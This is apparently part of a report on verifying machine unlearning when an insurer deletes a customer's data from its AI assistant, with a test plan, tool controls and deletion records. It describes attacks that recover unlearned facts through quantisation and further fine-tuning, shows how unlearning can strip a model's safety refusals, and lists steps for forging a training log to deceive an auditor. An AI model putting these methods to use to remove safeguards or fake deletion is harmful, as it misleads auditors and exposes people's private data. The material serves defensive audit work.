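Companies often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantisation can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes it as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, because it needs no special prompts or further training.

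*QUAIL* (2026) explains the mechanism. With N bits, the distance between neighbouring values is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N

If unlearning moves a weight by much less than one step, the old and new weights will usually round to the same value, so compression erases the change. Suppose the weights run from −0.08 to 0.08 and unlearning moves each one by 0.0002. With 4 bits the step is 0.01, so only about 2 per cent of the weights round to a different value. With 8 bits the step is 0.000625, and about 32 per cent do. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds that forgetting can depend on sharp directions in the weights, where even a little rounding noise undoes it.

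Compression did much less in the private-information audit. The table shows the average error on social insurance numbers for gradient ascent with the penalty.

| How the auditors read the model | Full precision | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Least likely digits | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The 4-bit version was harder to read from the bottom, so compression seems to have scrambled the order that revealed the numbers. Hu and colleagues write that combining compression with their readings improves recovery, which is true compared with compression alone. Compared with reading the uncompressed model, 8-bit compression improved recovery slightly in a few cases and 4-bit compression usually reduced it.

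They take this as a sign that private facts behave differently from the news articles and Harry Potter books used in earlier compression tests. A postcode is a separate, arbitrary string, whereas knowledge about a book is spread over many related facts. But the difference could also come from the unlearning method. The auditors used LoRA adapters, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that unlearning done this way survives 4-bit rounding much better than unlearning done on all the weights, which rounding often erases. Without a test of full-weight unlearning on the same invented people, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the type of fact and how much from the adapters. The adapters seem at least as likely an explanation to me, so the insurer shouldn't assume that compression is harmless for customer records.

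When recall rises after compression, the model should also be compared with one retrained without the deleted text. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, one of the scores for remembered text rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 after 4-bit compression. But a compressed model retrained without the text scored 35.4, so the rise alone doesn't show that the deleted text returned.

### Further fine-tuning

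A model that passes every test may still reveal the facts after more training. *Sleeping Secrets* measured this with names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. The researchers taught the addresses to six models with about 0.1 to 4 billion weights, then trained the models on unrelated text until they gave fewer of the addresses correctly. Further fine-tuning raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

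The most informative control applied the same update to two versions of one model. The version previously trained on the 100 test addresses went from 42 to 63 per cent correct, while the version never trained on them stayed at 13 per cent. The gain therefore depended on what the model had learned earlier. In another control, the fine-tuning data contained none of the test identities or correct addresses, and recovery still rose by about 14 to 15 points on both models tested.

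The effect was very small in two cases. An earlier version of the experiment paired invented names with random addresses. The model memorised 95 per cent of the addresses, but recovery fell to 1 per cent after the unrelated training and rose only to 2 per cent after the later fine-tuning. Without the addresses at Enron's own domain, which many of the people shared, recovery also barely rose with that fine-tuning, from 46.0 to 46.7 per cent.

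Further fine-tuning made almost no difference after NPO either. The share of addresses the model gave went from 71.0 to 71.3 per cent with a moderate setting and stayed at 32.0 per cent with a stronger one. This is limited evidence for NPO, because the model with the moderate setting still gave 71 per cent of the addresses before the further fine-tuning. Outside this check, the facts had faded through ordinary training, not deliberate deletion. The main results therefore show that low recall doesn't prove a fact has been deleted, but they don't measure how often deliberately deleted facts can be recovered.

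The practical risk for the insurer comes from its own maintenance, because each time it trains the assistant on a new line of insurance, it changes the weights of a model it had already tested.

### What random canaries can miss

Random canaries have an advantage over real addresses because nobody can guess them. Any sign of a canary in the model's scores must come from training, whereas a tester using real addresses has to separate memorization from good guessing.

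But the same randomness may make canaries understate the risk to real people. In *Sleeping Secrets*, later fine-tuning brought back addresses that resembled names or shared a company's domain, but hardly any random ones. Real customer records contain many such patterns. Keller's policy number may encode the year she joined, her email address probably contains her name, and her street narrows down her postcode. Even if a model has lost most of a structured record, a little fine-tuning may be enough to restore it.

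Only five of Sweeney's trials used structured records, and none tested further fine-tuning. His low AUCs are reasonable evidence that random strings are gone as measured by a ranking test, but weaker evidence that the facts in a customer file would be.

Canaries are still useful for finding secrets at the bottom of the ranking, since the postcodes and social insurance numbers in the audit were random too. A company about to run a memory phase should plant both random codes and invented customers whose names, addresses and claims follow the same patterns as real ones. The insurer can't add them to θ_AMS now, but if it trains on customer records again, it can include a few hundred invented customers and practise deleting them.

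### A test plan for the insurer

If the insurer reruns the safety phase from θ_A in March as planned, the tests are a check for mistakes, such as an address left in the safety examples or a memory adapter loaded by accident. If it has to edit θ_AMS instead, the tests are its only evidence that the facts are gone.

Both the rerun and a full subtraction of the memory update are meant to remove all customers' records, so the insurer can test 1,000 randomly chosen customers as well as Keller. It should set these criteria before seeing any results. They are suggestions based on the arithmetic above, not an established standard.

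| Test | Procedure | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Ask for Keller's address and policy number in 30 wordings each, with ten replies per wording | No reply contains either |
| Ranking, Keller | Rank each of the two against 999 realistic decoys | Neither is among the ten most or ten least likely, unless θ_A also puts it there |
| Ranking, other customers | Rank 1,000 addresses against 31 decoys each | Raw AUC within 0.03 of θ_A's; first places and last places each exceed θ_A's by no more than 20 |
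| Output probabilities | Start the answer, then read the most and least likely characters of 1,000 policy numbers | No more correct characters than from θ_A, allowing for chance |
| Compression | Repeat all of the above on 8-bit and 4-bit versions | The same criteria, with θ_A compressed in the same way |
| Further fine-tuning | Give copies of the new model and θ_A the next training the company plans, then repeat the tests | Recovery rises no more than it does for θ_A |

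The rule for Keller's back surgery needs to be looser, because there are few common types of claim and a model trained without data about her may still guess the right one. The insurer can check whether the new model gives "back surgery" a higher probability for her than θ_A does.

Before testing the new model, the insurer should run the ranking and probability tests on θ_AMS, which ought to fail them clearly. θ_AMS may well pass the direct questions because it refuses to answer. The insurer should keep it offline for these tests and destroy it, along with the file of true answers, once the new model has passed. As a similar precaution, Sweeney publishes his canary generators but not the trained models, which may contain the canaries.

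The criteria can give wrong results. A model that retains neither of Keller's two facts still has about a 4 per cent chance of ranking at least one of them among the ten most or ten least likely answers, so a single failure warrants a second test with new decoys and wordings. The test of 1,000 addresses could also miss a leak that affects 1 or 2 per cent of customers. If the insurer were deleting only Keller's data, it couldn't use the address test, and its evidence would be limited to a few facts about one person.

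If the rerun model fails, the insurer should look for the mistake, first by searching the safety examples for the leaked facts, and then rerun the phase. If an edited model fails, the engineer can adjust the edit, but the next round of testing needs new questions and decoys. After two or three failures, it would be better to take the assistant offline and build a new one from θ_A, even if that means writing new safety examples.

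## Preventing misuse of the tool and false claims of deletion

A tool that can delete Keller's address from a model can also delete the model's refusals. An engineer might do this by accident, and a thief or a dishonest employee might do it to get a model that answers harmful requests. Even if the company uses the tool properly, the company can mislead Keller by claiming more about the deletion than its evidence supports. The company therefore needs controls on how people use the tool and a way to ensure that what it tells her matches its evidence.

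### Why the tool has two uses

Gradient-based unlearning uses a set of examples, and memory subtraction uses a pair of checkpoints. Neither method's formulas depend on whether the training taught an address or a refusal, so only the company's own labels distinguish the two.

Removing refusals on one subject can weaken them on others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues also removed refusals on the subject they labelled "safety". They first released the results in November 2025, then published them in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the refusal study described earlier. The table shows the percentage of test requests the Mistral model refused. The last column comes from a separate run that also trained on refusals from the other subjects and on harmless requests.

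| Subject | Original model | "Safety" refusals removed | Removed, with retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |

The abstract's claim that the retained examples largely restored the other refusals is true for cybersecurity but not for bias, where they restored less than a third of the loss. On a Qwen model, cybersecurity refusals fell from 93 to 13 per cent, then rose to 55 per cent with the retained examples, while privacy refusals did not recover at all.

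The loss of refusals again had almost no effect on a general-knowledge test. Qwen's score fell by 0.2 points while its cybersecurity refusals fell by 80. The researchers had chosen versions whose score on part of that test fell by less than 3 per cent, so a company using the same rule to approve releases could have approved these models.

A tool's settings can change refusals even when the forget set contains no refusals. Dang and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from a Llama 3 model while steering its activations along a direction related to refusal. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.8 to 100 per cent, but only to 4.8 per cent with a random direction. A variant with the opposite effect cut refusals of harmful requests from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent, while the random version left them at 98.1 per cent. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the random version removed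 hardly any hazardous knowledge. On a second model, Zephyr, the refusal-related direction had smaller effects, of 29 and 41 percentage points.

The model that refused every harmless request had lost much of its hazardous knowledge and only 1.3 points of general knowledge. A team that measured only those two losses would have missed the refusals and called the edit a success.

### Controls on the tool

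No single control covers both accidents and deliberate misuse. The table lists five that the insurer could combine.

| Control | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the forget set | Refusals or other safety examples among the facts | Damage through shared weights or the tool's settings |
| Separate requester, approver and operator | One person adding material to a genuine request | Several people acting together, or sharing a mistake |
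| Refusal tests before release | Lost or excessive refusals, whatever the cause | Damage on subjects nobody tested |
| Restricted access to checkpoints and traces | Someone running the tool privately | Copies that have already left the company |
| Review of unusual requests | A request aimed at a policy rather than a fact | A harmful request that looks ordinary |

The most likely accident is that an engineer puts refusals in the forget set by mistake. A text search for every training example that mentions Keller will find her claim file, but also the refusals that name her. If all of these go into the forget set, the tool will unlearn the refusals along with her address. Software can prevent this by accepting only examples listed in the memory phase's data and flagging any whose reply is a refusal.

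Memory subtraction has no forget set to inspect, so the company has to verify the checkpoints instead. It can record a hash of each checkpoint file when a training phase ends. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Before a deletion, the software can use the hashes to confirm that the two checkpoints are the ones recorded at the start and end of the memory phase.

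Many companies don't let the person who requests a payment also approve it, and the same rule should apply to deletions. A privacy officer would confirm that Keller's request is genuine, and a second person would approve the exact forget set, retain set and settings. An operator would then run the tool, which should accept only files whose hashes match those of the approved files. Dang and colleagues similarly recommend documenting and reviewing the forget set, retain set and target concept before deployment.

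A model should be released only if it passes the refusal tests. Someone other than the operator should run them, using prompts the operator hasn't seen. Sweeney's rule for choosing among edits is a useful starting point, but the company should add a count of refusals in generated replies and a limit on refusals of harmless requests. Mushtaq and colleagues recommend testing a broad range of safety subjects after any removal of refusals, and their results suggest doing the same after removing facts.

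The company should compare each release with a fixed baseline rather than with the previous release. Otherwise, if it allows the refusal rate to fall by one point per deletion and handles one deletion a month, the rate could fall by 12 points in a year without any release failing the test.

Deletion brings sensitive files together, so it matters who can access them. Sweeney's method, for example, needs all three checkpoints, including θ_AM with its customer files, as well as the safety examples and the training trace. The company can keep these files on a restricted server, where the operator submits a job and receives test results instead of weights. A restricted server offers no protection once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone can then edit them on their own computer.

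Most deletion requests concern a person, a document or a contract. A request to delete "everything about insurance fraud" should go to someone who knows the safety policy, and so should a series of small requests that together cover a whole subject. Keller's request is ordinary and should not wait for that review, because it has a legal deadline.

### Keeping a trace without keeping the data

The company would like to keep the full training trace to prove what it deleted. But the trace of the memory phase leads back to Keller's record, and its checkpoints can reproduce her address. The trace of the safety phase also contains her name if the refusals mention her.

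If a company replaces a person's record with a hash, someone can still recover the address in it. A town might have 20,000 addresses, and a computer can hash them all in under a second to see which one matches. Mixing a long random key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Once the company destroys the key, nobody can test guesses against the hash, but an auditor can no longer confirm which record it stood for.

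Filters create a similar conflict. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that a company may have to retain information to block it. They mention a Facebook tool that asked people to upload their own intimate images so the company could find and remove copies from its platform. Likewise, an insurer that filters Keller's address needs some representation of it in the filter.

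Rerunning the safety phase from θ_A removes most of the conflict. The company can keep the trace of the new run, which used no customer records. If the company replaced the named refusals, the run also used none of Keller's data. The company can destroy the trace of the memory phase because the new model doesn't depend on that phase.

An edited model is harder to document because an auditor needs the checkpoints that contain the data to repeat the edit. The best compromise is for the auditor to repeat the edit and the tests on the restricted server before the company destroys those checkpoints, then watch the company delete the files. Afterwards the company keeps the signed findings, the test scores and hashes of the model files, but not the address. Nobody will be able to repeat the audit later, which is a real loss, but if the company kept θ_AM for years to prove that Keller's data was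 gone, it would still have the data.

### How an honest team can overclaim

Suppose the company edits its model, sees it pass every test, and writes to Keller, "We have permanently removed all your data from our AI." Each part of that statement could be wrong even if the company believes it.

A fact described as "removed" may only be suppressed. Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. An engineer who finds that a person's address no longer appears in a thousand answers may sincerely believe that it is no longer in the weights.

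Whether a company has deleted "all your data" depends on how well it searched. A neighbour's claim about a burst pipe may name Keller and give her address, and a search of her own file would miss it. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with photographs. A company asked to remove pictures of someone has to decide whether to include family photographs and pictures with that person in the background.

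A claim that a fact was "permanently" deleted may not hold, because later training can bring back facts that a model no longer gives. A claim that it was deleted from "our AI" could also cover the database, the filter's list of blocked addresses and old checkpoints, none of which the edit changed.

A true claim about deletion can still mislead. If the company retrains without Keller's records, it can correctly say that the new model never learned them. She may take this to mean that the assistant can't reveal her surgery. But a user could type in her age, her job and the name of her physiotherapist, and the model could infer the surgery from what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues describe this possibility using a patient whose data a company has fully removed. They also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons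 licences. Mickey Mouse appeared in those images only in people's personal photographs, but the model still produced recognisable pictures of him.

### What an outside auditor can verify

An auditor who can only ask the assistant questions can show that a deletion failed if the assistant reveals the address, but can't show that it succeeded. The auditor also needs to know the true address to recognise a leak, so the company must have a lawful way to share it.

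An auditor who has the model's weights can run the stronger tests from the previous section, including ranking, compression and further training. These tests are more likely to find hidden data, but they don't show how the company made the model.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a log of every training step would not settle that question, because a company can forge the log without changing the model. Even if the auditor checked the log and found Keller's record in none of the steps, the company might still have trained on it.

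Their argument relies on how training uses batches. At each step, the software averages the corrections from a batch of examples, and different batches can produce almost the same average. A dishonest company could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Take the true log, including every saved set of weights.
2. Find the steps whose batches included Keller's record.
3. For each of those steps, find a batch without her record that gives nearly the same correction.
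4. Put the substitute batches in the log and leave the weights as they were.

Different processors round numbers differently, so an auditor who repeats a step accepts it if the distance between the logged and repeated weights is at most a small tolerance ε. If every substitute falls within this tolerance, the log passes and the model appears never to have been trained on Keller's record.

Larger batches make forging easier because averages vary less. With b examples in a batch, and σ² for the total variance of the corrections from single examples,

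chance that a batch's correction is at least ε from the expected one ≤ σ² / (b × ε²)

If σ is ten times ε, the limit is 10 per cent for batches of 1,000 and 1 per cent for batches of 10,000. Two batches that are both within ε of the expected correction differ by at most 2ε, so the company could swap them if the auditor tolerates that difference.

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches that excluded one chosen image and kept the batch that best reproduced the original training step. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one millionth. When they drew the substitute batches from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth.

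"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's final weights nor the sequence of weights during training can prove unlearning. The only claim a company can make that an auditor could check is that it ran a particular procedure designed to remove the data. The company would also need evidence that it ran the procedure correctly.

### How far the argument reaches

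Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not defeat every way of checking a log. They don't think their result negates earlier progress on unlearning, but they want researchers to redefine the goal and restrict training to make forging harder. They leave language models to future work.

Forging a log for Keller's case would probably be harder than for handwritten digits, because an image of a seven resembles thousands of others, while few records contain the words "14 Mill Lane". Fine-tuning also often uses small batches, in which one record makes up more of the correction. Mushtaq and colleagues chose among batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. At those sizes, the limit in the example above exceeds 100 per cent, so the theorem gives a forger no guarantee, though forging may still be possible.

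An auditor can also catch some forged logs by comparing them with the model's outputs. If a model assigns unusually high probability to a random canary, it almost certainly trained on that canary, even if the log doesn't list it. Finding no such mismatch wouldn't prove that the log is genuine, though.

The conclusion also matters more for some duties than for others. If a regulator has ordered the company to destroy models built from unlawful data, the auditor has to examine the procedure. Keller is mainly concerned with whether anyone can recover her address. That depends on what the model contains now, so tests of the weights are relevant evidence even if they can't establish anything about the model's history.

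Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which produces a proof that a particular calculation used particular data. They recognise that the proof would also have to cover where the data came from, because a company could run a genuine calculation on substitute batches. They expect the checks to cost too much for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could carry them out.

The insurer has a simpler option because it can rerun the safety phase. Before any future memory phase, it should deposit a hash of θ_A with an outside party so that it can later prove the checkpoint existed before the customer records arrived. For the present model, the auditor must rely on dated back-ups or similar records. The auditor can then inspect the safety examples, run the training on a machine the insurer doesn't control, and compare the result with the insurer's new model. The auditor should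 also check that the public assistant uses that model.

### A model deletion record

Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts to remove or suppress data, rather than demand perfect results. To show that it made such efforts, the insurer needs a record written at the time. The record should not contain the deleted facts, and a separate, restricted register can link the request number to Keller's name. The results below are invented.

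| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 0417, received 2 March; identity confirmed 4 March |
| Duty | Article 17: data no longer needed |
| Data covered | Address, policy number, one health claim; also all other records from the memory phase |
| Search | Claims database, training files, neighbours' claims, safety examples, chat logs |
| Method | Safety phase rerun from θ_A; no editing of the shipped model |
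| Files | Hashes of θ_A, the safety examples, the training code and the new model |
| People | Privacy officer, approver, operator and tester, all different |
| Deletion tests | 600 replies to direct questions, no leaks; ranking, probability, compression and further-training tests passed |
| Refusal tests | 300 of 300 requests for private details refused; six other subjects no worse than the baseline; no rise in harmless refusals |
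| Outside check | Auditor repeated the run on 20 March and obtained the same weights |
| Destroyed | Shipped model, θ_AM, memory update, adapter and back-up copies, 24 March |
| Kept | Archived claim file, for the legal retention period |
| Known limits | The model can guess, and can repeat details that users supply |
| Next test | Before the next training update or compressed release |

The company should record failures too. If the first version failed the refusal tests and the third passed, an auditor needs to know, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a model passes by luck.

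### Wording the claim

The company can then choose a sentence that matches its evidence. The wordings below apply only if the company has also dealt with the database and other copies, or has told Keller what it is keeping.

| Evidence | Wording the company could use |
|---|---|
| The assistant, with a filter or an edited model, passed tests of its answers | "We have changed our assistant to make it less likely to reveal your data. It did not reveal your address or policy number in our tests, but the model may still contain them." |
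| An edited model also passed tests that used its weights, including compression and further training | "We have edited our model to remove your data. Specialists with full access to the model could not recover it using the methods we tested. Other methods might." |
| The company trained a replacement from a checkpoint that predates the data, and an auditor repeated the run | "We have replaced our model with one trained without your customer records, and an independent auditor has checked this. The assistant could still guess details about you or repeat what someone tells it." |

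Sweeney's published results do not support the second wording, because he tested secrecy only by ranking secrets against decoys. A company using his method would have to run the other tests itself or tell Keller only that a ranking test found little sign of the data.

The insurer can use the third wording if the March rerun and the audit go as planned. If the auditor hasn't finished by 2 April, when the reply to Ana Keller is due, the company should leave out the words about the audit and send her the result later. It should also send the letter privately, because a public announcement that it has deleted her records would reveal that she had been a customer.
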